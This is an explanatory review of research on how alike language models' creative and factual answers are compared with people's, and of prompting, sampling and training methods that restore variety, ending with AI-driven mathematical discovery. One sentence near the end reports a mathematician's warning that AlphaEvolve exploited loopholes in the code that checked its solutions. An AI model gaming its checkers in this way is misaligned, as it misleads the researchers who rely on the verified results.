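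The paper received a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. In announcing the award, the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) suggested that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten different ones, while ten models might give similar ones, but Jiang and colleagues had not asked any people for metaphors.

### One favourite metaphor

The study's most famous illustration plots 1,250 answers to the request "Write a metaphor involving time". The original text described the answers as forming "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this description in September 2026. They collected 750 new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had another model label what each answer compared time to.

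A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in only 13.6 per cent. (The shares total more than 100 per cent because some answers offered several metaphors.) Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 of their own answers, from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of those, a thief in 4.5 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. Both sets have one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones, rather than two clusters. The plot could easily mislead because it reduces embeddings to two dimensions. When Schaeffer and colleagues drew similar plots of their own data, the two dimensions preserved only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation.

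Of the 750 answers, 617 gave a single metaphor, and 85.1 per cent of those used a river. The effective number of metaphors in this group was 1.86, and ten answers drawn from it at random would all use a river about one time in five. The effective number for all 750 answers was higher, at 6.23, because 132 of them offered several metaphors. Most of those 132 came from five of the models.

Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics by most of Schaeffer and colleagues' measures of similarity. They had chosen the other eleven in advance, including love, silence, travel and the Internet. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify, and the effective number of ideas averaged 3.34. That is a narrow range for 750 answers, but wider than the time example suggests.

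### What counts as a high score

Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for pairs of answers to different questions, a comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues consider too lenient. Those pairs had a median similarity of only about 0.11.

For their stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues searched the original study's data for pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used a language model to sort the answers to 15 questions by main idea, and a clustering program to group the answers to 50 questions by their embeddings. The median similarity of the different-idea pairs was 0.70 with the language model's labels and 0.72 with the clusters. The share of these pairs that passed 0.8, the mark the original study had treated as a sign of convergence, was 20 per cent with the labels and 32 per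 cent with the clusters. A score of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea.

The original study reported that 61.2 per cent of same-question pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, even with a sampling method designed to add variety. That is 3.1 times the lower estimate for different-idea pairs and 1.9 times the higher one. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared. Even this excess doesn't show that models are unusually repetitive, because some people would also give the same idea, such as comparing time to a river, which is at least as old as Heraclitus.

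The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is just as hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues worked out that about 22 of the 25 models would be represented if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is closer to the minimum of one than to 22. But nobody knows what the count would be for 25 varied human writers who each answered the same question 50 times.

Only answers from people could settle this, and those are becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot with paid volunteers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

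In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues published a revised version of their paper. They describe "two visually prominent regions" in the plot of time metaphors, with the weaver as the secondary one, and acknowledge that the pairs of answers to different questions are "not a matched baseline". They also acknowledge that embedding similarity may miss some kinds of creative variation and that the study does not establish a cause. The abstract still reports a "pronounced" hivemind effect and "strikingly similar outputs" from different models.

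The revision leaves little disagreement about the measurements. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the high similarity among a single model's answers, with an average of 0.805 across their newer models and twelve topics, and they found a stronger preference for the river than the two-cluster description implied. The original study had not shown that people's answers are more varied.

### People answering the same questions

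Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supplied much of the missing comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from a public collection with answers written by volunteers, keeping only prompts with at least three human answers. They had 23 models answer each prompt 50 times and scored all the answers with the embedding program that Jiang and colleagues used.

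The table combines their results with those of Schaeffer and colleagues. The scores for different questions and different ideas are medians, and the others are averages. Both studies used the same embedding program but different questions and models.

| Pair of answers | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, models | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same question, different ideas, models | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
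| Same question, two people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same question, two models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same question, one model twice | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Two people's answers have a similarity of 0.66, so the shared question seems to account for most of the rise from 0.11 to 0.75, as Schaeffer and colleagues had suspected. The remaining difference of 0.09 between two models and two people is the fairest estimate of the hivemind effect, because each pair has two separate authors. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the 13 languages, but less alike in Basque.

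The difference of 0.20 between one model and two people is a less fair comparison, since it sets one author against two. Davey and colleagues defend it on the practical grounds that most people hear from many different humans but consult the same few models, so a single model's repetitiveness affects everyone who relies on it. For the bookseller, the gap between 0.86 and 0.75 suggests that asking two different assistants will usually give her more variety than asking one assistant twice.

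The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and longer texts tend to overlap more. Davey and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison of one model with two people using only the first 500 characters of each answer, and the difference hardly changed. The difference also appeared when they measured how many short sequences of characters two answers shared, which requires no embedding. They did not run these checks on pairs of different models. A few very small models seemed more varied than people in some languages, but only because their answers were gibberish.

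Two people's answers were also less similar to each other than models' answers that expressed different ideas. Models may share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike, although the difference in the questions could also explain this. Researchers have to compare ideas separately from wording to find out whether models' ideas are more alike than people's.

### Stories that sit in the middle

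Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared the plots of stories written by people and by language models. They took 44 writing prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs post short stories. For each prompt, they used popular human stories of 200 to 300 words that different users had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that one writer was unlikely to have copied another. Ten models then wrote stories from the same prompts.

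Judges read a reference story and two other stories from the same prompt, then picked the one whose plot was closer to the reference. The researchers first had two people judge each of 100 such sets. When the reference came from one model and the other two stories came from a different model and a person, the judges picked the model's story 91 per cent of the time. The two judges agreed on 86 per cent of the sets.

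The researchers then used a program to cover every combination of authors, comparing the stories by their themes, actions and outcomes. Its choices matched the human judges' 82 per cent of the time. When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the reference, the program picked that candidate 80 to 90 per cent of the time for most of the larger models. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, it picked the human candidate only 30.8 per cent of the time.

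That last figure is well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. A person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. A similar pattern appears if people's stories are points on a circle with a radius of 1 and a model's story is at the centre. The model's story is then exactly 1 away from each person's, while two randomly chosen people's stories are about 1.27 apart on average.

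Thennal D K and Hatzel therefore describe the largest models as converging on a "mean" narrative. This is the best evidence so far for McBride's picture of a centre of gravity, though the models were assistants, and their training could have moved them to that centre. The smallest models in the study don't fit the picture well, because their stories were similar to one another but fairly far from people's. A model can therefore be repetitive without being typical of human writing. Each human story had also received at least 100 reader votes, and popular stories may be more distinctive than what an average person would write.

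### Facts from models and from the web

The bookseller's plan also depends on what she knows about her options. Wright and colleagues measured how wide a range of facts models supply. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 different wordings for each topic. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims. A program then grouped claims that implied each other, so that the same fact in different words counted once.

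For comparison, the researchers took up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. A more varied source needs a larger sample to cover its range, so they trimmed the models' samples until these were about equally complete. The effective number of claims per topic averaged 3,110 for the web pages, nearly 19 per cent more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied of the models. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' samples. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) puts GPT-5 18.7 per cent below Google, but by the study's figures it is about 16 per cent below.

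This comparison favours the web because forty pages can have forty authors, just as comparing one model with several people favours the people. The researchers also didn't check which claims were true, and false claims add to the variety. Still, the result suggests that training a model on a huge amount of text doesn't ensure a wide range of facts in its answers. Larger models gave a narrower range than smaller ones. Letting models use search results widened the range, from an average effective number of about 940 to about 1,600.

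Newer models in most families supplied a wider range of claims than older ones, but Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite trend in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared only models from different companies released at about the same time. One of their tests was the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object such as a shoe. The average distance between models' answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 questions from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

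These trends are compatible, because Wright and colleagues measured the range of each model's claims, while Patel and colleagues measured the distance between models. Each company's model could be giving a wider range of answers even as the models become more similar to one another. The fall on the Alternate Uses Task may also overstate how much the ideas have converged. Patel and colleagues treated each model's whole list of uses as one text, so if newer models write longer lists, the lists will overlap more even when the individual ideas are no more alike.

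### Individual gains and collective sameness

A model can score well on a test of originality while giving much the same answers as other models. Patel and colleagues describe a test that asks for a list of words as unrelated to one another as possible. Models beat the average person, but more than 90 per cent of their lists contained the word "ocean". Wenger and Kenett (2026) found the same pattern more generally in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, 102 people and 22 models took three standard tests of verbal creativity. The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, but they resembled one another much more than people's answers did.

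People who use models can also produce work that is more alike. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in 2024, in which some writers could see story ideas from an AI and others worked alone. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories more creative and better written, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

Suppose ten booksellers each write a rescue plan without help, and the plans score 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9 out of 10. The average is 5. An assistant then gives all ten the same plan, which scores 7. Eight booksellers now have a better plan, and the average rises to 7. But the effective number of plans falls from 10 to 1, and the only 9 is lost if its author trusts the assistant over her own judgement. The other booksellers still have a good reason to ask the assistant, but an investor who wanted to back the best of the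 ten plans would be worse off.

Later work supports both halves of this pattern, though not in every experiment. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI did better on creative tasks than people working without it, but their ideas were less diverse. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small increase in similarity among people who used AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the increase at about a third of a standard deviation. This means that a randomly chosen similarity score from AI-assisted work would be higher than one from unassisted work about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. People evidently select and rewrite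 much of what a model produces, so their work converges less than the models' own answers might suggest.

The individual gain from AI is less certain when the alternative is working with another person rather than alone. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* reports a preregistered experiment in which 68 pairs of people and 72 pairs of a person and GPT-4o took turns thinking of uses for objects and writing short stories. The pairs with an AI seemed more creative, but mainly because the AI wrote more. Their ideas were no more original or diverse than those of the human pairs, and people's own contributions were worse with an AI partner. The human pairs also worked together better as the session went on. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might be a better partner.

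De Rooij and Biskjaer found that ideas converged more when a task restricted what counted as suitable than when almost any idea would do, as in naming uses for a shoe. A rescue plan for a bookshop with a fixed lease, little cash and a particular set of customers is closer to the restricted kind. If the finding carries over, the plans booksellers make with an assistant will converge more than the average across all the studies suggests.

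## Whether prompting, sampling or further training restores variety

The right prompt can restore much of the variety missing from a model's default answers, so post-training must have hidden a good part of it without destroying it. Changing only the sampling method has restored less. Some newer training methods keep more variety from the start, but researchers have tested them mainly on small models. Several of these gains came partly from differences in wording, and few researchers checked whether the more varied answers were as good as the usual ones.

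### Changing how the program samples

The simplest remedy is to change only how the program draws tokens. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which sets its cut-off relative to the probability of the most likely token. With min-p at 0.1, the program keeps every token that is at least a tenth as likely as that one. If the bookseller's three possible first steps were single tokens, the cut-off would be 0.06, so the program would keep the lending scheme, which has a probability of 0.1, although top-p sampling at 0.9 discards it. When one token is nearly certain to come next, as happens halfway through a word, the cut-off rises and the program discards almost all the others. This is meant to make high temperatures usable, and Jiang and colleagues set the temperature to 2.

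With min-p sampling, fewer pairs of answers were near-duplicates with a similarity above 0.9, but 81 per cent still scored above 0.7 and 61.2 per cent above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that more general solutions had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure doesn't show that others would fail, and that min-p may not increase diversity at all. Schaeffer had earlier reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected, and found no advantage over ordinary or top-p sampling in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. The inventors interpret their second round of ratings as confirming that the method works. In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call sampling methods an important part of the solution, and favour training mainly because users wouldn't have to choose settings. That is a reasonable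 argument about convenience, but it no longer concerns what the models can do.

Raising the temperature alone has a modest effect on variety. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked GPT-4o for new products that would sell to students for under $50. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average embedding similarity between ideas. Diversity rose from 0.618 at temperature 0 to 0.679 at temperature 1, while ideas from students on a product design course scored 0.773. At temperatures above 1, the output often stopped making sense.

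A more elaborate method steers the model away from its typical answers. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, had a program draw 12 answers to the same request, average their embeddings to find their centre, and list the phrases that kept recurring. To generate a new answer, the program lowered the token scores of words from those phrases and subtracted a multiple of the scores that a smaller model gave, on the theory that whatever both models would produce is probably the consensus. Diversity rose by 85 to 167 per cent, depending on the type of task.

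The method needed a third component, fluency controls that excluded tokens to which the larger model gave very low probability. Without them, perplexity rose from about 23 to about 54,000, which means the text was gibberish. Stronger settings also made the answers less relevant to the request, and beyond a certain strength the answers' originality stopped increasing. Sixteen regular users of AI rated the method's answers more useful and coherent than the baseline's, and 11 of them would have used the strong setting for several kinds of task. The study is small, and it measures originality by distance from the model's usual answers, which odd word choices can increase. The method also needs direct access to a model's token scores, so the bookseller could not use it with an ordinary chat assistant.

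### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, changes only the prompt. The prompt tells the model to write five answers, sampled at random from the full range of possibilities, and to give each a probability. A variant requests only answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.10. The user then takes the whole list or draws one item from it, at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

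The method works because the most likely single answer differs from the most likely list of answers. Suppose post-training has left a model that always gives its most typical response. If asked twenty times for a rescue plan, it recommends discounts every time. If asked for five plans with their probabilities, however, it won't recommend discounts five times, because that would be a very strange list. The most typical list contains discounts, evening events, a loyalty card and perhaps the lending scheme, with a stated probability of 0.05. The bookseller therefore sees five different plans, even though the model still gives only its most typical response.

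Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities matters too, because a plain list tends towards equally weighted items, while a list with probabilities can approximate the distribution the model learned from its training text. They tested this by asking models to name American states. When asked for one state at a time, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large public collection of training text, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12.

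On poems, stories and jokes, the method multiplied diversity by 1.6 to 2.1. People who compared pairs of outputs also noticed the difference. Their average ratings are below, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

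Nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list in the case of jokes, and from the probabilities in the case of stories.

Some of the variety was in the ideas. Asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three stories, all about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend's curt email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a disc jockey who collapsed in the middle of a song.

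The estimate that Verbalized Sampling recovers two-thirds of a base model's diversity comes from poems by one model family, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The base model scored 45.4 per cent for diversity. With ordinary requests, the score was 20.8 per cent after imitation training and 10.8 per cent after preference training, but with Verbalized Sampling it stayed at around 30 per cent throughout. The variety that preference training appeared to remove was therefore still available. The third that was not recovered may include useful answers, but it also includes some of the off-topic text that base models produce.

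The scores probably overstate the variety the method produces when many people ask the same question. Zhang and colleagues pooled 30 answers from six requests. If all six lists had been identical, only 75 of the 435 pairs of answers would have matched, and the set would have looked varied. Ten thousand booksellers could all get the same five plans despite a high score. The repetition matters less if each bookseller picks a plan at random, especially from a long list. Terwiesch and colleagues found that ideas picked at random from GPT-4o's lists of a hundred scored 0.679 for diversity, compared with 0.452 for ideas generated one per session.

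Quality held up fairly well, although the judge was a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than people. The basic method lowered scores somewhat, though less for larger models, whose scores rose with versions that added a reasoning step or several rounds of requests. Asking for too many items at once made them worse. There is also some evidence, which does not depend on a judge's taste, that the extra variety was useful for training. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions each, then trained smaller models on worked solutions to them. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8 per cent on three mathematics tests. Training on questions requested one at a time reduced the average to 30.6 per cent, while plain lists raised it to 34.3 and the basic form of Verbalized Sampling raised it to 36.1.

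### Telling the model to avoid clichés

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording a prompt would restore variety. They added five variants, chosen in advance, to their original request for a metaphor on each of twelve topics. One asked for a creative metaphor, another told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and a third told it to consider what most language models would write and do something else. Each of fifteen models answered every version 50 times.

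All five variants raised diversity as measured from embeddings. The poet version raised it most, nearly tripling the number of dimensions over which the pooled answers spread, from 43.7 to 120.2. The improvement was much smaller when a model labelled the main idea of each answer. Under the strongest variants, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to about 4, which could easily have been chance. The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify also roughly doubled, to around 40 per cent, and those answers may contain new ideas or no clear idea at all. The rewordings evidently made the favourite metaphor less common, but most of the increase in measured diversity came from how the answers were written. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test quality.

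Telling a model to be bolder can even reduce variety. Terwiesch and colleagues gave a model 100 product ideas and told it to make each one bolder, then repeated the instruction on the results. Diversity fell to 0.575, well below the score for GPT-4o with no special instruction. Many of the revised products were now scented. Apparently the model tends to make ideas bolder in the same way, so revising each one separately made them all more alike.

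### Starting from different places

Giving each session a different starting point works better than giving every session the same encouragement. The table compares the diversity of product ideas that Terwiesch and colleagues collected in different ways. All the rows below the pooled models are for GPT-4o.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
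| Random personas, such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |
| New solutions to problems the students had identified | 0.739 |
| Random constraints, such as folding flat into an envelope | 0.735 |
| Short drafts revised to be more different, then expanded | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet in each request | 0.686 |
| No special instruction | 0.679 |

The pooled models were statistically indistinguishable from the students, but one of the four, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.756 alone, so pooling improved very little on the best single model. The sonnets had almost no effect, which suggests that the variation has to be related to the task. When Terwiesch and colleagues used more eccentric personas, even Martians, the ideas moved further from the students' ideas but still formed clusters.

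*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) explains why starting points matter. A crowd is inventive partly because each person knows different things. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might think of an app that plans hikes around migration seasons. Every session with a model, however, draws on the same combined knowledge and tends to start in the same place. People and models are also both prone to fixation, in which the first few ideas restrict the later ones. Once a model has suggested a device that tracks progress, its next suggestions tend to involve tracking progress too.

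Researchers compared 99 people with 99 GPT-4o sessions, each producing ten ideas for fitness products. For their main measure, they had GPT-4o sort every idea by fitness area, psychological need and type of product, which allows 810 combinations. They chose this over embeddings because wording can distort embedding similarity scores. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of 0.37, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart skipping rope scored 0.71. The people covered 208 combinations and the model covered 89. Sessions with the personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs covered 164. Sessions with ordinary personas picked at random from a public collection, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, covered 208, the same number as the people.

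Ordinary personas made fixation worse, since the retired politician stays in the prompt for all ten ideas. To counter this, Deng and colleagues had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct from one another, and only then write them out in full. With 83 participants in each group, this is how many combinations they covered:

| Source of the ideas | Usual procedure | Titles first, then revision |
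|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 152 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | not reported for 83 | 240 |

Combining personas with revision beat people by 22 per cent, and revision did not help the people themselves. The revision step also used the word "bolder", which had produced the scented products in the other study. The results probably differed because the model here revised ten titles together and had to make them different from each other, so it could not give them all the same bold feature. In a further check, revision helped less when the model produced its ideas one at a time.

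GPT-4o was therefore sorting its own ideas along with people's, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the sorting, and also when two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced the ideas. By default, though, GPT-5.6 Sol's ideas were less varied than GPT-4o's. When Deng and colleagues looked only at first ideas, in groups of ten sessions, people's ideas covered about 14 of the 28 categories, GPT-4o's about 9 and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 4. The remedy is still necessary with newer models, at least on this task.

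This is the clearest evidence that models have a wide range of ideas available, because it counts kinds of product instead of wordings. Some of the variety came from the personas, as a sceptic such as McBride could argue, but the model still had to get from a persona such as a retired politician to a fitness product. The categories are also broad, so two different wearable devices can count as the same idea, and a new combination of categories is not necessarily a new product.

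Deng and colleagues do not establish whether the more varied ideas were any good. Terwiesch and colleagues measured quality only for their original comparison, in which potential customers said how likely they were to buy each product. Ideas from plain GPT-4 were seven times as likely as the students' to be in the top tenth. On average, the further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted to buy the product. A company can still benefit from exploring ideas unlike GPT-4's, because it develops its best idea and can discard the rest, but it should expect to discard more of them.

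### One prompt for everyone

Another large test found that prompts made ideas more unusual but no more different from one another. For *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 81 short briefs for products, services, strategies and procedures, and gave them to five models with 25 prompts. Some prompts walked the model through an established creativity method, such as TRIZ, a system for solving engineering problems. Others were written for language models. One approach was to have the model sort its first suggestions into categories and then look for something outside all of them.

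All the prompts based on creativity methods scored higher than the plain requests on the study's measures of creativity. The elaborate procedures had no general advantage over short instructions to go beyond the obvious and include wild or playful ideas. But different models still made similar suggestions, most of which leaned towards digital technology. The scores came from embeddings, which are sensitive to style, and no person judged the ideas. Still, the similarity between models fits the story study, where different models also produced similar plots.

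Differences in what varied between sessions may help explain the conflicting results. Carichon and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues gave every model the same prompt within a given comparison. A shared instruction to be unusual can change all the answers and still leave them similar to each other. Deng and colleagues gave every session a different persona, which made the answers more varied. If ten thousand booksellers all tell their assistants to avoid clichés, many of them may get the same second-best-known idea. A bookseller who describes her own lease, customers and neighbours gives the model a starting point that nobody else has.

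Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the Olmo 3 models that no method applied at inference, when a finished model answers questions, can restore the diversity lost in training. This appears to contradict the findings above, but the method they tried was suppressing the model's reasoning. They did not ask for several answers at once, assign personas or tell the model to differ from its first idea. Their result is therefore compatible with the success of Verbalized Sampling on Tülu 3. Giving the Olmo 3 models the same list requests would test their conclusion directly.

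### Rewards that keep rare answers

Developers could also change the training so that users need no special prompts. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small correction to the reward, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation. Ordinary reward training preserves the reference model's odds between two equally good answers, so a rare good plan stays rare. The correction pays rare answers a bonus that exactly cancels this disadvantage. Among the answers whose reward passes some threshold, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called z, and gives every other good answer y the reward

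new R(y) = R(z) + β × log[π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(z)/β) × π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) × exp(R(z)/β)

The rare answer's probability cancels out, so every good answer becomes equally likely. If the discount plan has a reward of 1, β is 0.05 and the reference model gives the lending plan one-fifteenth as often as the discount plan, the lending plan has a reward of about 1.14.

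When the task was to print either 1 or 2, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, while many runs with the correction produced both numbers about equally often. The results on realistic tasks were more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on real chatbot requests and tested it on creative questions. It gave an average of 4.0 distinct kinds of answer before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary reward training, and 4.1 or 4.6 with the correction, depending on the form of the penalty. The margins of error were about 0.25, so only the 4.6 suggests a real gain. The wording also became more varied, but embedding diversity did not improve, so the count of distinct kinds is the only evidence that the ideas became more varied. A separate reward model scored the answers from training with the correction higher than those from ordinary training.

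They also applied the correction to a model that designs drug molecules. In one task, the model found about 4 per cent more distinct high-scoring molecules with the correction than with the standard method, 6,834 compared with 6,569. The number of broadly different groups among them did not rise, averaging 59 with the correction and 67 with the standard method.

The correction preserves rare plans but cannot add ones that the model never produces during training. It also makes every answer above the threshold equally likely, so an excellent plan is more likely than an adequate one only if the threshold falls between them.

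### Training a model to play several roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method that trains one model to answer in several different ways on demand. During training, the prompt gives the model only a role number from 1 to 6, and each role answers the same question. An answer earns a reward for quality and, if its quality passes a threshold, another for its distance from the nearest of the other five answers. The researchers set the threshold for each question by scoring five answers from the original model. Penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages, which are easy ways to make answers look different. When the user leaves out the role number, the model answers normally.

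In 100 answers to a request for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. Across four open-ended tests, the average embedding distance between its answers rose from 0.164 to 0.419. Adding role numbers to the prompt without the training had a much smaller effect. The paper also reports that quality rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent, but this is the model's average on seven standard tests of subjects such as mathematics and reading, taken without role numbers. These tests show that the training did not damage the model, but they did not measure the quality of the varied answers.

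The paper reports mixed scores for the varied answers themselves. In the version without reasoning, quality rose on a test of creative questions but fell slightly on two tests of scientific ideas. With reasoning, diversity on the creative questions more than tripled, from 0.258 to 0.800, while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On the test most like planning, which asked the model to propose the next research contribution from a set of earlier papers, MoDA barely changed diversity, and quality fell slightly.

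In one example, such training went slightly wrong. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. After training, the six roles gave six different books, which is far more varied. But the model now seems to favour similar titles, since four of the six were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. *The Night Fire*, a recent crime novel, also doesn't regularly appear in lists of top books.

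### Available answers and new ones

These experiments support the view that post-training hides part of a model's range of answers. The better experiments show that models can produce many more kinds of answer than they do by default, and that some of the extra answers are worthwhile. They provide much weaker evidence that the answers are original.

Verbalized Sampling counts it as a success when the model's answers match its training text. It judged the list of American states good because the list reproduced how often people had written about each state. Matching the training text can restore plans that people have already written about, but it doesn't test whether the model can devise new ones.

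The other studies usually use words such as "novelty" and "originality" to mean distance from the model's own ordinary answers. Khan and Wester measure distance from the centre of twelve samples, and Carichon and colleagues measure distance from the ideas that plain requests produced. An idea can score well on either measure and still be common in business textbooks. Terwiesch and colleagues did ask potential customers how novel the products seemed, and the customers found GPT-4's ideas, before any attempt to diversify them, slightly less novel than the students'.

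Their last experiment suggests that GPT-4o may be unable to produce some of the ideas people have, however many it generates. They measured the distance from each student's idea to the closest idea from GPT-4o as the model produced more ideas. The average distance was 0.546 with 100 ideas from the model and 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. The model might have matched it eventually, or might never have produced it. Even a match would not show that the model's idea was new.

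This distinction may not matter to most people who want a plan. The bookseller would be glad of the lending scheme even though booksellers in eighteenth-century Britain already ran circulating libraries, which lent books to subscribers.

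## Whether models find solutions that were not in their training text

Language models have found solutions that were not in their training text, including proofs that specialists had sought for decades. The best evidence comes from mathematics and cryptography, where a checker can confirm that a solution works and enough experts know the literature to recognise a new result. Most of these solutions combine known techniques in ways nobody had managed before. The evidence is weaker for research ideas, because people can't tell what an idea is worth until someone carries it out.

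Experts' knowledge of the literature matters because a model can retrieve an answer that a field has overlooked. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had found existing solutions in published papers that the person who maintains the list of problems didn't know about. This risk is much lower for a famous conjecture, because many people would have noticed a proof.

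### Generate, score, keep, vary

A propose-and-test system repeats four steps. A model writes a batch of candidates, usually short programs. A checker runs and scores each one. The system keeps the best candidates, then puts a few of them into the model's next prompt with instructions to improve on them.

Saving the best candidates and building on them can matter far more than generating a large number of candidates. Suppose a good solution differs from the standard one by six unusual changes, and the model makes each change about once in a hundred attempts. If it starts afresh every time, it will make all six at once about once in a trillion attempts. But if each change improves the score by itself, the system can keep each one while it waits for the next, and it will have all six after about 600 attempts. Such a system can therefore accumulate flukes of sampling, which were the only novelty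 Felin and Holweg expected from models.

The method depends on intermediate steps scoring better than what came before. Even with a perfect checker, the system might discard the bookseller's lending scheme, because lending books makes her shop worse off until she has also changed the Christmas order and the discounts.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, was the first well-known system of this kind built on a language model. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, where the goal is to pick as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each of n dimensions, so that no three lie on a line. The model wrote a small function that gave every point a priority, instead of listing points itself. A fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line, and the score was the number of points added. In eight dimensions,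 FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. A run used around a million programs written by a model that is now very old.

AlphaEvolve, its successor from May 2025, edits whole programs and uses stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. On more than fifty open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. The mathematician Terence Tao, who later tested it with three co-authors on 67 problems, warned that it was extremely good at finding loopholes in the code that checked its solutions. Other systems have needed fewer attempts. For example, Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve found a record packing of 26 circles in a square after about 150 programs.

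The systems behind the discoveries of 2026 pass on written reasoning as well as scores. Agents, which are copies of a model working on their own with software tools, propose hypotheses, test them and write reports that later agents read. This partly solves the problem of first steps that earn no reward, because an agent can explain why an idea deserves more work before the idea has produced any results.

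### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers are exponentially faster than ordinary ones at some problems whose input has a hidden pattern, such as factoring large numbers. In 2009, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture which implies that quantum computers have no such advantage on yes-or-no questions about random inputs. In November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, which its research system had found using a non-public Anthropic model.

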